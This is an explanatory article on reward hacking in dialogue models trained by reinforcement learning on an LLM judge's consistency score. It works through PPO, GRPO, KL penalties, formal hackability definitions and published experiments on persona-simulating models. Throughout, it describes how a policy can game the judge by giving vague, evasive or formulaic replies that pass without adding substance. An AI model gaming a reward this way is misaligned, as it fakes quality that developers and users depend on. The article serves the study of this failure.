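# Reward hacking when dialogue models are trained on an automated judge's consistency score

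## Automated judges, consistency scores and reward hacking

A dialogue model is a language model that holds a conversation, either as itself or as a character. Developers can train one by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces replies, something scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. The scorer is often an LLM judge, a second language model prompted to rate or compare replies. A judge can rate consistency, meaning whether a reply fits the model's persona (the written description of the character it plays) or what the model said earlier. Training on this score might make a model more consistent. It might also make the model vague or repetitive, since a reply that makes few new claims is less likely to contradict anything. There is little direct evidence about which of these happens and under what conditions.

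Suppose a model plays Ruth, a retired nurse who lives in Leeds with her two dogs, and someone asks, "Do you have any pets?" The model could give a specific answer that fits the persona, such as "Yes, two dogs. Fern is fourteen and going deaf." It could contradict the persona by answering, "No, I've never kept animals." Or it could evade the question by saying, "Pets bring so much to a home, don't they?" A judge that checks only for contradictions gives the specific answer and the evasive one the same passing score.

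### Why developers want consistent characters

Much of the demand for consistency comes from simulation. Conversations with real students and patients are costly to collect, so researchers use language models to simulate them, but these user simulators tend to slip out of character. In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) describe simulated patients with depression who are "cured" after a few turns of counselling. They also describe earlier work on training AI teachers, in which the simulated student was easily persuaded to adopt a learning style that was easier to teach, so the teacher model could earn its reward by changing the student rather than by teaching well.

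Earlier training is probably part of the cause. Most chat models have been fine-tuned on human ratings, which, as Abdulhai and colleagues note, often pushes them towards a cheerful helpfulness that doesn't suit the role of a depressed patient. The length of the conversation may also contribute, because the opening instructions may have less influence on the model as the conversation grows.

Newer models still drift. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) ran 1,200 conversations of 28 turns each, in which GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open-weight models played a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day. Every four turns, four LLM judges filled in an 18-item symptom questionnaire about the student. Repeating the full persona during the conversation cut the estimated rate of drift by 35–38%. Instructions written on the spot to correct whichever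 behaviour had slipped cut it by 87%, but this requires another model to monitor the conversation. No method removed the drift. Leins and colleagues point out that if a simulated beginner starts to answer like an expert, the results of a usability test are meaningless.

A consistent character can still change, though. *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (2026) distinguishes therapeutic change from technical drift. A patient may validly move from denying a problem to acting on it over several sessions, but the aggression of an antisocial personality should not fade just because the conversation got long. *PatientAct* (2026), a method for simulating therapy clients, gives its LLM judge a list of signs of artificiality, including a client who resolves core issues within a single session. People therefore want something like a believable person who remains the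 same person, and avoiding contradictions is only part of that.

### One training step

In reinforcement learning the usual name for the model under training is the policy, because one can treat it as a rule that assigns a probability to every possible reply. A training step on a consistency score runs roughly like this:

1. The policy receives the persona and the conversation so far, and samples one or more replies.
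2. The LLM judge compares each reply with the persona, or with the speaker's earlier lines, and returns a score. In the simplest case the score is 1 for consistent and 0 for inconsistent.
3. An update algorithm adjusts the policy's weights so that high-scoring replies become more probable and low-scoring ones less probable.
4. A penalty holds the policy near the model it started as, and the cycle repeats with new conversations.

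Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, is one of two common algorithms for the update. It compares the reward a reply earned with the reward that a separately learned value function predicted, and makes replies that did better than predicted more likely. It also clips the update, so once a reply's probability has moved by more than a set fraction, say 20%, in the rewarded direction, moving it further brings no gain.

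Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), samples a group of replies to the same prompt instead of using a value function. It subtracts the group's average score from each reply's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. It then makes each reply more or less likely according to the result.

Suppose GRPO samples four replies to the question about Ruth's pets. The judge gives 1 to the reply about Fern, 1 to the remark about pets in general, and 0 to two different denials. The average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the two passing replies each get a normalized score of (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1, and the denials each get −1. The update therefore reinforces the specific reply and the evasive reply equally. If all four replies had passed, each would have scored the average, and the judge's scores would have contributed nothing to the update.

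Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, state that GRPO can reinforce a pattern only when the policy samples it and the judge rewards it. Some exploits of judges are strange strings that a model almost never produces by chance, but ordinary chat models probably produce plenty of pleasant generalities already.

The penalty in step 4 is the KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey of the field, give the standard objective, which in slightly simplified notation is

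$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\tilde r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* the reply, r̃ the judge's score, π the policy and π_ref a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the starting model. The divergence is the logarithm of the ratio of a reply's probability under π to its probability under π_ref, averaged over replies sampled from the current policy. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence. PPO's clipping limits the size of each update, while the KL penalty limits how far the policy moves from the reference model over all updates. The penalty doesn't depend on the quality of the replies, so a shift towards vagueness is penalised as much as an equally large shift towards precision.

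### Proxy rewards and reward hacking

Nobody can fully express the quality of a conversation as a number, so training maximises a stand-in called the proxy reward. When the proxy is a consistency score, the true reward is whatever people want from the character, which normally includes answering questions and having something to say. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward without achieving the quality it stands for, or while reducing that quality.

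Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made the idea exact. Write J(π) for the total reward that a policy π earns on average. A proxy and a true reward are *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

In words, the proxy and the true reward rank the two policies in opposite order. The paper's example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally valuable to the owner. If the proxy counts only the attic, a robot that cleans just the attic scores 1 and a robot that cleans the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner would rather have two clean rooms than one. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal is possible. An incomplete proxy can therefore be harmless, depending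 on what it leaves out.

A consistency score leaves out qualities such as detail. One version of Ruth might answer ten questions in detail and slip once, scoring 0.9, while another answers all ten with pleasant generalities and scores 1.0. Anyone who wanted to practise counselling on Ruth would choose the first version. This makes the score hackable by Skalse and colleagues' definition, which requires only that such a pair of policies exist and assumes nothing about the path training takes. Experiments are needed to find out whether training leads from the detailed Ruth to the vague one.

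*Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a later definition that is closer to practice. It reserves "proxy" for a reward that correlates with the true reward on the behaviour of some base policy, which makes the proxy at least sensible to optimise. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates the matching definition of hacking, under which such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy. For dialogue, this suggests an approximate test, which is to check whether qualities that the judge never scored are worse after training than before.

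Evasion would differ in one respect from the better-known cases of reward hacking, in which the policy learns to exploit a bias in the judge. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built such cases on purpose by adding a bonus to an LLM judge's score whenever a reply had an irrelevant feature, such as self-praise. They trained a small model with GRPO in eight settings. In six, the score with the bonus kept rising while the score without it stalled or fell.

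The judge that passes Ruth's remark about pets has no such bias. Its verdict is correct because the remark contradicts nothing. The fault is in what the developer asked it to check. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, counts this as reward hacking too, because its definition includes "under-investment in unmeasured quality dimensions" as well as exploiting learned rewards and manipulating tests.

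### How to measure evasion and formula

An evasive reply avoids the question or makes few statements that anyone could check. A formulaic reply reuses wording or structure from other turns or other prompts, whatever the context. The two can go together, but a model can also be specific and formulaic, for instance if Ruth brings up her two dogs in every answer. Five measures cover most of the ground:

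- **Checkable statements per reply.** Split the reply into separate claims about the speaker or the world and count those that could be true or false.
- **Share of neutral replies.** A reply can stand in three relations to a fact in the persona: it follows from the fact (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or leaves it unaffected (neutral). A rising neutral share may signal evasion.
- **Share of questions answered.** Take every turn that follows a question and label whether the reply gives what the question asked for.
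- **Distinct n-grams.** An n-gram is a run of *n* words, and the measure divides the number of different n-grams by the total number. "My two dogs and my two cats" has six word pairs, five of them different, for a score of 5/6. Stock phrases pull the score down.
- **Similarity to the speaker's earlier turns.** Count the word runs that a reply shares with earlier lines, or compare numerical representations of their meaning.

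Research on politicians offers a ready-made scheme for measuring the share of questions answered. Thomas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *SemEval-2026 Task 6*, organised a competition to detect evasion in political interviews. One entry, *ttda704 at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026), describes the scheme's three levels, which are divided into nine finer types: clear reply, ambivalent and clear non-reply. Only an explicit answer counts as a clear reply, while declining to answer, claiming ignorance and asking for clarification are clear non-replies. The ambivalent level holds the subtler types, which another entry, *CLaC at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026), defines in one line each. Dodging ignores the question altogether, and a "general" answer is less specific than the question required. Deflection starts on topic but makes a different point from the one asked about, which describes Ruth's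 remark about pets quite well.

Applied to the three replies, the measures of evasion come apart from the contradiction check:

| Reply | Contradiction check | Relation to "two dogs" | Checkable statements | Answers the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes, two dogs. Fern is fourteen and going deaf." | 1 | entailment | 4 | yes |
| "No, I've never kept animals." | 0 | contradiction | 1 | yes |
| "Pets bring so much to a home, don't they?" | 1 | neutral | 0 | no |

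Each measure can mislead if a researcher relies on it alone. "I drove to Whitby on Sunday" is neutral towards Ruth's persona but still specific. Distinct n-gram scores tend to fall as texts get longer, so a comparison needs samples of equal length. Some characters should be evasive, since a guarded patient who answered every question fully would be out of character. The sensible comparison is between the trained model and the same model before training, with the same personas and questions.

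A consistency score contains none of this information, partly because of what the judge is given. In the persona study by Abdulhai and colleagues, the judge behind the training reward receives only the persona and a single line of dialogue. It can't tell whether the line answers a question, or whether the speaker has already used the same line four times. It must also label the line as either contradicting the background or aligning with it, so the label for a neutral reply depends on how the judge happens to read it. For another score in the same study, the judge does receive the conversation history, but it is prompted to look only for earlier lines that clearly conflict with the new one, so a speaker who repeats an old line word for word would normally pass.

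Variety and consistency scores may conflict even before any training. When Abdulhai and colleagues scored untrained simulators, they found Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's dialogue "a lot more diverse" than a Mistral model's, and they attributed Llama's lower persona-consistency scores to this diversity. However, they judged diversity by reading the conversations, not by measuring it, and the two models come from different companies and differ in many other ways.

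## What theory predicts about consistency rewards

A consistency score is an average of yes-or-no verdicts, so one can work out which replies maximise it before anyone trains a model. Take the two scores that Abdulhai and colleagues define for single lines of dialogue. Let *P* be the persona, *r*₁ to *r*_T the speaker's lines, and *J* the judge's verdict on a pair of texts, 1 for consistent and 0 for inconsistent. Prompt-to-line consistency is the share of lines that the judge finds compatible with the persona:

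$$C_{\text{prompt-to-line}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} J(P, r_t)$$

Line-to-line consistency compares each line with every earlier line by the same speaker and keeps the lowest verdict:

$$C_{\text{line-to-line}} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}\, \min_{i<t} J(r_i, r_t)$$

Because of the minimum, a single conflict fails a line. Suppose Ruth, the retired nurse from Leeds, speaks four lines. In the first she says she never learned to drive, and in the fourth she says, "I drove to Whitby on Sunday." Her persona doesn't mention driving, so all four lines can pass the persona check, for a score of 1.0. The fourth line conflicts with the first, so only two of the three later lines pass the other check, for a score of 0.67.

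A line with no checkable content passes both checks. An exact repeat of a line that passed also passes, unless it conflicts with something the speaker has said since. The repeat is as consistent with the persona as the original was, and it doesn't contradict the original. If Ruth answers everything with "Oh, you know, life goes on," an accurate judge gives her 1.0 on both scores.

Real judges depart from this ideal, and some of their errors mainly affect detailed lines. In one of Abdulhai and colleagues' sample conversations, a speaker called Ethan describes abseiling down a cliff to reach an injured hiker. The judge fails the line because Ethan "has no stated background in search and rescue or climbing", treating a detail missing from the persona as a contradiction. In another sample, a student called Anaís twice thanks her partner for the interest in her story, and her conversation scores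 1.0. The judge is also told to check whether the intention behind a line fits the persona, which could in principle catch replies that are too bland for the character, but it didn't catch Anaís's.

### Rewarding entailment instead

Vague replies do well on these scores because a neutral reply counts as consistent. A developer can choose otherwise. Mesgar, Simpson and Gurevych (2020), in *Improving Factual Consistency Between a Response and Persona Facts*, trained a dialogue model on a reward with several terms, one of which pays for entailment and charges for contradiction:

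$$R_1 = \frac{1}{|p|}\sum_{f \in p}\Big[P_{\text{entail}}(f, y) - c\,P_{\text{contradict}}(f, y)\Big]$$

Here *p* is the set of persona facts, |*p*| is their number, *y* is the reply, and the two probabilities come from a small classifier that labels pairs of sentences as entailment, neutral or contradiction. The weight *c*, which the paper sets to 2, makes the penalty for a contradiction larger than the reward for an entailment. A neutral reply gets zero reward, so "I don't know" no longer gets the highest score.

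The best reply is now a recital of the persona. Ruth's persona contains three facts: she is a retired nurse, she lives in Leeds and she has two dogs. If the classifier is always certain and right, four possible answers to "Do you have any pets?" score as follows:

| Reply | No contradiction | Entailment minus contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes, two dogs. Fern is fourteen and going deaf." | 1 | +0.33 |
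| "Pets bring so much to a home, don't they?" | 1 | 0 |
| "No, I've never kept animals." | 0 | −0.67 |
| "I'm a retired nurse and I live in Leeds with my two dogs." | 1 | +1.00 |

The last reply would score highest even if the question were about the weather. Mesgar and colleagues point out this weakness, and a model they trained on this term alone ended up repeating persona facts.

The persona doesn't mention Fern's age, so the detail is neutral and earns Ruth no points under either reward. She can only lose points for it, if the classifier misreads it or if she later gets it wrong. A scorer that checks replies against a fixed list of facts can't reward new detail, although new detail is much of what makes a character believable.

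Mesgar and colleagues call neutral replies "a trivial way to avoid contradictory responses", and their comparison of single-term rewards fits that description. The model trained only for fluency produced the fewest contradictions (0.20%), and 99.35% of its replies were labeled neutral. The model trained only for consistency produced far more entailments (34% against 0.46%) but also more contradictions (1.36%), because it talked about the persona more often and so had more chances to get it wrong.

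### How far optimisation shifts replies towards vagueness

A tie between vague and specific replies doesn't by itself make a model vague. For that, specific replies have to score lower on average, and training has to act on the difference. The objective with a KL penalty has an exact solution that shows how strongly it does so. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives it in a few lines. Set the derivative of the objective with respect to each reply's probability to zero, while requiring the probabilities to sum to 1. The logarithm of a reply's new probability then equals the logarithm of its old probability, plus its reward divided by β, plus a constant. In other words:

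$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(\tilde r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Rewards affect the optimal policy only through their differences. If one reply scores higher than another by Δ, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the first reply over the second by exp(Δ/β). At β = 0.1, a difference of 0.3 multiplies the odds by about 20.

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose that before training, Ruth gives a vague reply 10% of the time and a specific one 90% of the time, such as: "Two dogs, Fern and Moss. Fern's fourteen and going deaf, and Moss came from a rescue centre last spring." That reply makes about seven checkable statements. Suppose also that the judge has a 5% chance of marking each statement as contradictory, independently of the others. A specific reply then passes with probability 0.95⁷, or about 0.70, while a vague reply always passes.

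If the verdicts are random, the objective depends on the average score, so the two kinds of reply enter the formula with rewards of 0.70 and 1.0. The share of vague replies at the optimum is

$$\frac{0.1\,e^{1/\beta}}{0.1\,e^{1/\beta} + 0.9\,e^{0.70/\beta}}$$

which comes to about 69% at β = 0.1 and 98% at β = 0.05. According to *ARMOR* (2026), a paper on stabilising this kind of training, coefficients of 0.1 or less are standard practice. At β = 1, which the paper uses as a stress test, the vague share would rise only to 13%. Abdulhai and colleagues list no KL coefficient among their training details, so one can't place their runs on this scale.

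The result is sensitive to both the judge's error rate and the number of statements per reply. At β = 0.1, the vague share is 29% if the judge wrongly flags 2% of statements instead of 5%, and 18% if it wrongly flags 1%. With three statements per reply and the original 5% error rate, the share is 32%. Ruth could therefore give fewer than seven details without leaving them all out, and a model under this pressure might say a little less in each reply.

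The KL penalty restrains this shift less than one might expect, because the starting model already produces vague replies. *ARMOR* describes the general problem that the penalty discourages replies that are unlikely under the reference model, but does not discourage abandoning other good replies. If the policy gives up specific replies altogether and keeps the vague ones in their original proportions, it moves a KL distance of ln(1/0.1), or 2.3. At β = 0.1 the resulting penalty is 0.23, less than the 0.30 gained each time a vague reply replaces a specific one. Completely adopting a strange exploit that starts at one reply in a million would incur a penalty of 1.38, more than the entire range of the score.

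The actual shift may be smaller than calculated, because a training run usually stops before it reaches the optimum. However, GRPO divides scores by the group's standard deviation, which is at most 0.5 when scores are 0 or 1. This at least doubles every difference in score relative to the penalty, so the same β allows a bigger shift.

### When the argument fails

The example assumes that Ruth can make a specific reply safer only by making it less specific. Suppose instead that the judge is exact and the policy can learn which specific replies will pass. Out of every 100 of Ruth's original replies, 10 are vague, about 63 are specific and safe, and about 27 are specific and contain a contradiction. Training removes the 27. Of the 73 left, 10 are vague, or about 14%.

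Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, proves the general result that, with a reward of 0 or 1 and a small β, the optimum approaches the starting model filtered to passing replies, with their relative odds unchanged. If the starting model was nine times as likely to give one passing reply as another, that ratio stays the same. The contradictions disappear, as the developer wanted, and evasion barely increases.

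| Share of vague replies at the optimum (10% at the start) | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts on specific replies are unpredictable | 13% | 69% | 98% |
| Exact judge, and the policy can learn which replies are safe | 12% | 14% | 14% |

So a large rise in evasion requires either judge noise or a policy that can't tell safe claims from unsafe ones. Both conditions give the same numbers. Suppose the judge makes no errors and 5% of Ruth's claims are wrong, but the model can't tell which. It can then change only how often it is specific, not how often its specific claims are correct. The penalty therefore depends only on the share of vague replies, and the best share at β = 0.1 is again 69%.

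Whether a real model meets this condition probably depends on the kind of claim. The persona is in the prompt, so a capable model should be able to check "two dogs" against it. It is harder for a small model to check Fern's age against the one it invented forty lines earlier.

Judge noise favors vague replies only if it affects specific replies more. If the judge also flips a random 10% of all its verdicts, vague replies start to fail as well, the gap in average score narrows from 0.30 to 0.24, and the vague share at β = 0.1 falls from 69% to 55%. Some of the noise in practice is random in this way. In a sample conversation about Zeus, the judge used by Abdulhai and colleagues described all five of a student's lines as fitting the student's learning style, yet it ended three of the five verdicts with the word for a contradiction, so the conversation scored 0.4.

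Wang and colleagues, who built biased judges on purpose, model a judge's score as the true reward plus a bias plus noise. In those terms, random false alarms about details are partly a bias, because they only ever lower the score and they lower it more for replies with more details. They therefore don't average out over a long training run.

The illustration assumes a 5% rate, but error on this scale is plausible. Abdulhai and colleagues report that their judge agreed with human raters on 75–90% of persona verdicts, depending on the task. Not all of the disagreement reflects judge error, since the raters agreed with each other only 71–75% of the time. The figures also don't separate false alarms about details, which the argument depends on, from other mistakes.

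Predictable judge errors lead to a different outcome. If a judge always fails details that are missing from the persona, as it failed Ethan's rescue story, the policy can learn to avoid them. Its replies would then be vague or limited to the listed facts. Ruth would still say that she has two dogs, but she would stop mentioning their names and ages, and over a long conversation she would have to repeat herself.

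### Stock phrases and saturation

Repetition can also arise with a perfect judge. A very simple policy might store one adjustable number for each possible reply, with higher numbers giving higher probabilities. Gradient ascent on the average score changes each number in proportion to the reply's current probability times its score minus the average. If two replies both pass but one is 100 times as likely, its number rises 100 times as fast, so its lead grows as long as some other replies still fail.

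This may favour generalities. A specific answer about Ruth's dogs can be worded in thousands of ways, each of them rare, whereas a stock pleasantry has only a few common wordings. A neural network shares its weights across wordings, so the simple policy is only a rough guide. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also argues that the objective of maximising expected reward creates the pressure to collapse, and that the KL penalty only opposes that pressure.

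Dymetman describes another way to reach the same result. The network may be unable to represent the filtered model exactly, in which case training can only approximate it. His toy example has five possible outputs, three of them valid. One candidate policy stays close to the filtered model but gives a valid output only 93% of the time. Another gives a valid output 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single output. With these numbers, the repetitive policy scores higher on the objective once β falls below about 0.064. Lowering β to remove the last few contradictions could therefore make a dialogue model formulaic, even if the judge makes no mistakes.

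Once nearly every reply passes, a state called saturation, further training on the consistency score won't undo any vagueness that earlier training caused. Dymetman notes that infinitely many policies achieve a perfect average on a pass-or-fail reward, from one that keeps the full variety of passing replies to one that always gives the same reply. Only the KL penalty still separates them, by favouring the policy closest to the starting model, and some recent training recipes leave it out. The simulators trained by Abdulhai and colleagues reached saturation, with average consistency scores of 0.90 to 0.99, but a high average doesn't show whether the replies are specific.

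### Longer conversations

The line-to-line score also favors vague replies more strongly as the conversation gets longer. Suppose, again for illustration, that a specific line has a 1% chance of conflicting with each earlier line, independently. The tenth line has nine earlier lines to conflict with, so it passes with probability 0.99⁹, about 91%. The sixtieth has 59 and passes about 55% of the time. A vague line still always passes. With the same 10% starting share of vague replies and β = 0.1, the optimum would be 21% vague replies at the tenth line and 91% at the sixtieth.

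If training credits early lines with later scores, it may also reward Ruth for staying vague about her past in those lines, because her later lines can't contradict details she never gave.

The available measurements don't support this simple picture. Abdulhai and colleagues found that line-to-line scores for untrained Llama and Mistral simulators rose as conversations grew longer. They suggest that a simulator that has drifted from its persona still tends to produce lines that agree with one another. Assuming a 1% chance of conflict for every pair of lines, regardless of what the speaker has already said, is probably too pessimistic, because the model can read its earlier lines and follow them.

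The length effect also depends on which score the developer trains on. Prompt-to-line consistency compares each line only with the persona, so the test is the same for the sixtieth line as for the first. Abdulhai and colleagues used this score in their training experiments, so the calculation for the sixtieth line doesn't apply to those experiments.

### When a proxy rises and quality falls

The standard measurements of how a proxy reward diverges from the true reward as a policy improves on the proxy come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human ratings were too expensive to collect at the scale required, so Gao et al. used a large reward model, which they called the gold model, in place of people. They trained smaller proxy models on 100,000 pairs of responses labelled by the gold model, then optimised language models against the proxies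 and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

The proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Gao and colleagues fitted the gold score as a function of *d*, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. For reinforcement learning they found

$$R_{\text{gold}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

and for best-of-*n* sampling, which draws *n* responses and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest, they found *d*(*a* − *bd*). The constant *a* describes the early gains, and *b* describes how quickly further optimisation spoils them. Larger proxy models had a smaller *b*. The best-of-*n* formula also passed a fair test: they chose it using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it predicted results up to *n* = 60,000.

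If a proxy equals the true reward plus well-behaved random noise, selecting for a high proxy score partly selects for noise that happens to raise the score. The true reward then grows more slowly than the proxy, but it still grows. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true reward mainly to a proxy that stops tracking quality once responses move outside the data it learned from. They compare this with a proxy that ignores relevant features, as a consistency judge does when it takes no account of detail. Ruth might follow a similar curve, improving while training removes her plain contradictions and getting worse once the remaining gains in score come from saying less.

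That curve is a conjecture, and the fitted constants don't carry over to it. Gao and colleagues' proxies were trained to imitate a judge of overall quality, whereas a consistency judge measures one component of quality and may measure it well. Their runs do suggest some caution about the KL penalty, which gave no better gold score at a given distance from the starting model and acted much like stopping early, although they warn that this might depend on the training settings.

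Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add the amount of data behind the proxy. In their theory and experiments, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

where *M* is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and *K* is the KL budget, the distance that the policy may move. Once *K* exceeds log *M*, a larger budget brings no further true gain and risks overoptimisation. More data helps slowly: going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles the logarithm and raises the ceiling by about 41%. The law fitted experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and much smaller proxies closely, with R² between 97% and 99%.

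A prompted LLM judge has no such training set, so a developer can't use this formula to calculate a safe KL budget, but the reasoning behind the ceiling is still relevant. In Aouad and colleagues' proof, a policy can't reliably pick better responses using information that the comparisons don't contain. If a judge gives the same verdict to a detailed reply and an empty one, collecting more of those verdicts doesn't help show which reply is better.

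### Consistency without commitment

A result from outside dialogue shows the evasive solution in its purest form. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, wanted to find out what a language model represents as true without using any labelled answers. They turned each yes-or-no question into two statements, one answering "yes" and one answering "no", and trained a small classifier on the model's internal activations to give each statement a probability of being true. If *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ are the two probabilities, consistency requires them to add up to 1. The corresponding loss, which training minimises, is

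$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \big[p^{+} - (1 - p^{-})\big]^2$$

The classifier can reduce the consistency loss to zero by answering 0.5 to everything, but its answers then carry no information about any question. Burns and colleagues therefore added a confidence loss, the square of the smaller of the two probabilities. Answering 0.5 twice gives a confidence loss of 0.25, while answering 1 and 0 gives a loss of zero. The confidence loss alone also fails, because a classifier can reduce it to zero by giving both statements a probability of 0. With both losses, the method averaged 71.2% accuracy across ten datasets, against 67.2% for the best comparison method that also used no labels.

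The answer of 0.5 closely resembles Ruth's remark about pets. Both avoid inconsistency by committing to nothing, so a score that measures only consistency can't rule out either. But Burns and colleagues trained a classifier on a frozen model and didn't change how the model talks. Their degenerate solution is a property of a formula, and they didn't observe a chatbot learn it.

Adding a reward for commitment removes the empty solution but doesn't guarantee the intended one. Burns and colleagues' combined loss stays the same if every "true" and "false" is swapped, so minimizing the loss can't determine which label is which. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) found that such methods can also detect some other prominent feature of the text instead of the model's knowledge. A dialogue reward with a bonus for specific claims would have a similar problem. The remark about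 pets would no longer be a winning answer, but Ruth could collect the bonus by inventing a new detail in every line, relevant or not, as long as none of them clashed.

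## Training on an LLM judge's persona-consistency score

The most direct evidence comes from Abdulhai and colleagues, who trained user simulators with PPO on an LLM judge's verdicts about persona consistency. The simulators' consistency scores rose sharply. The researchers were studying whether training could keep simulators in character, so they didn't measure signs of evasiveness, such as a lack of checkable statements or repeated phrases. In a 2026 follow-up, one of these simulators rarely contradicted itself over a 50-turn interview, but it also rarely answered the questions. Neither study compared a simulator's evasiveness before and after training.

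### The experiment

Abdulhai and colleagues kept the assistant fixed and trained the user simulator that talks to it, the reverse of the usual setup. They trained the simulator, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, separately to play chat partners, students and patients. Each chat partner had a life story of a few hundred words. Each student had one of 27 learning styles, such as learning through stories. Each patient had a short description of a problem, such as severe imposter syndrome.

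The training had three stages:

1. Untrained Llama, Gemma and Mistral models played both sides of conversations between 10 and 60 lines long, which produced about 39,000 lines.
2. The simulator learned to predict the next line in these conversations. This is supervised fine-tuning, and it involves no reward.
3. PPO trained the simulator further. The reward for each line was the prompt-to-line verdict of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters.

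Abdulhai and colleagues also compared PPO with Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), which learns from a fixed collection of lines, each labelled desirable or undesirable. They used the consistency scores to assign the labels.

The judge sees only the persona and one line, writes a sentence of reasoning, and must then answer YES or NO. Besides fitting the persona, the simulators' instructions require the chat partner to share details as well as ask questions, the student to demonstrate knowledge, and the patient not to recite the background. A simulator could ignore all three of these instructions without losing any reward.

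### Scores before and after training

| Prompt-to-line consistency | Untrained | Supervised fine-tuning | KTO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open conversation | 0.619 | 0.980 | 0.968 | 0.981 |
| Education | 0.824 | 0.826 | 0.585 | 0.994 |
| Mental health | 0.657 | 0.561 | 0.339 | 0.904 |

The scores for the trained models are averages over 40 new conversations with ten personas. Compared with the untrained model, the share of failing lines after PPO was 95% lower in open conversation, 97% lower in education and 72% lower in mental health. The paper's abstract gives a lower figure for the reduction in inconsistency, "over 55%".

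Some of the improvement came before PPO. In open conversation, supervised fine-tuning alone reached 0.980, and PPO added only 0.001, which is tiny compared with the variation between conversations (a standard deviation of about 0.04). The fine-tuned model hadn't received any reward for consistency, yet it scored higher than all three of the models whose lines it had imitated: Llama (0.619), Gemma (0.871) and Mistral (0.955). Perhaps imitation made the unusual lines that the judge tends to fail rarer, but nobody has checked. If the chat partner did become blander, most of the change may have happened before reinforcement learning began.

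The effect of the reward is clearer in the other two roles, where supervised fine-tuning brought no gain or lowered the score. KTO did worse than no training in both, although its labels came from the same kind of verdict as PPO's reward. One difference is that KTO trains on a fixed set of lines, while in PPO the simulator generates new lines and the judge scores them. The simulator could learn to be consistent this way, but it could also learn the judge's quirks.

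The PPO patient still drifted, scoring 0.953 in ten-line conversations and 0.877 in sixty-line ones. The untrained patient fell from 0.738 to 0.571 over the same range. Each length had only ten conversations, so small differences between lengths mean little.

Abdulhai and colleagues also defined a score called Q&A consistency. The judge writes five multiple-choice questions about the persona, the simulator answers them at different points in the conversation, and the judge compares the simulator's answers with the correct ones. PPO did not train on this score, so a rise in it would have been good evidence of real consistency. The paper describes computing the score for the trained models but reports only their prompt-to-line consistency, the score that PPO maximised.

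### What passes and what fails

The paper includes nine sample conversations with the judge's verdict on every line. They illustrate the tasks and the score, including which kinds of line earn a reward, but the paper doesn't present them as output of the trained simulators.

According to his persona, Ethan, whose cliff rescue the judge failed, grew up in Wisconsin and works for a brewery there. In his first line he claims to come from the Pacific Northwest and to work for a search-and-rescue non-profit, and the judge rightly fails it. The rescue story comes next and also fails. Ethan then talks about the mentor who brought him to the non-profit, his five years there, and how inspiring he finds the communities it serves. He never returns to his real background in these three lines, but he is less specific about the false one, and all three pass, giving the conversation a score of 0.6. Without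 the earlier lines, the judge can't identify the non-profit, and an interest in conservation suits his persona.

The patient Alex, an IT technician with imposter syndrome, shows how a model can score well by reciting its persona. The judge fails a line about constantly fearing that everything will come crashing down, and another about a humble father who always expected the worst. It passes a line in which Alex attributes success to luck and finds compliments hard to accept, which is almost a paraphrase of the persona. But the judge doesn't fail every invented detail. It passes a line in which Casey, a student with social anxiety, describes parents who brushed aside Casey's opinions, although the persona doesn't mention any parents.

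Generic lines can also pass. A student with a "solitary" learning style asks a series of textbook questions about neurons, such as how the myelin sheath forms. Almost any of the 27 learning styles could produce these questions, and the judge passes four out of five. In the last one, the student also writes the teacher's answer, and the judge passes the line because it checks only for a conflict with the persona.

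Two other students show the most striking contrast. One is supposed to propose case studies but instead mentions Napoleon's charisma in all five lines and his downfall in four, and scores 1.0. The other, who likes to connect different subjects, links Zeus to Greek tragedy, ideas of justice and Stoic philosophy, but scores 0.4.

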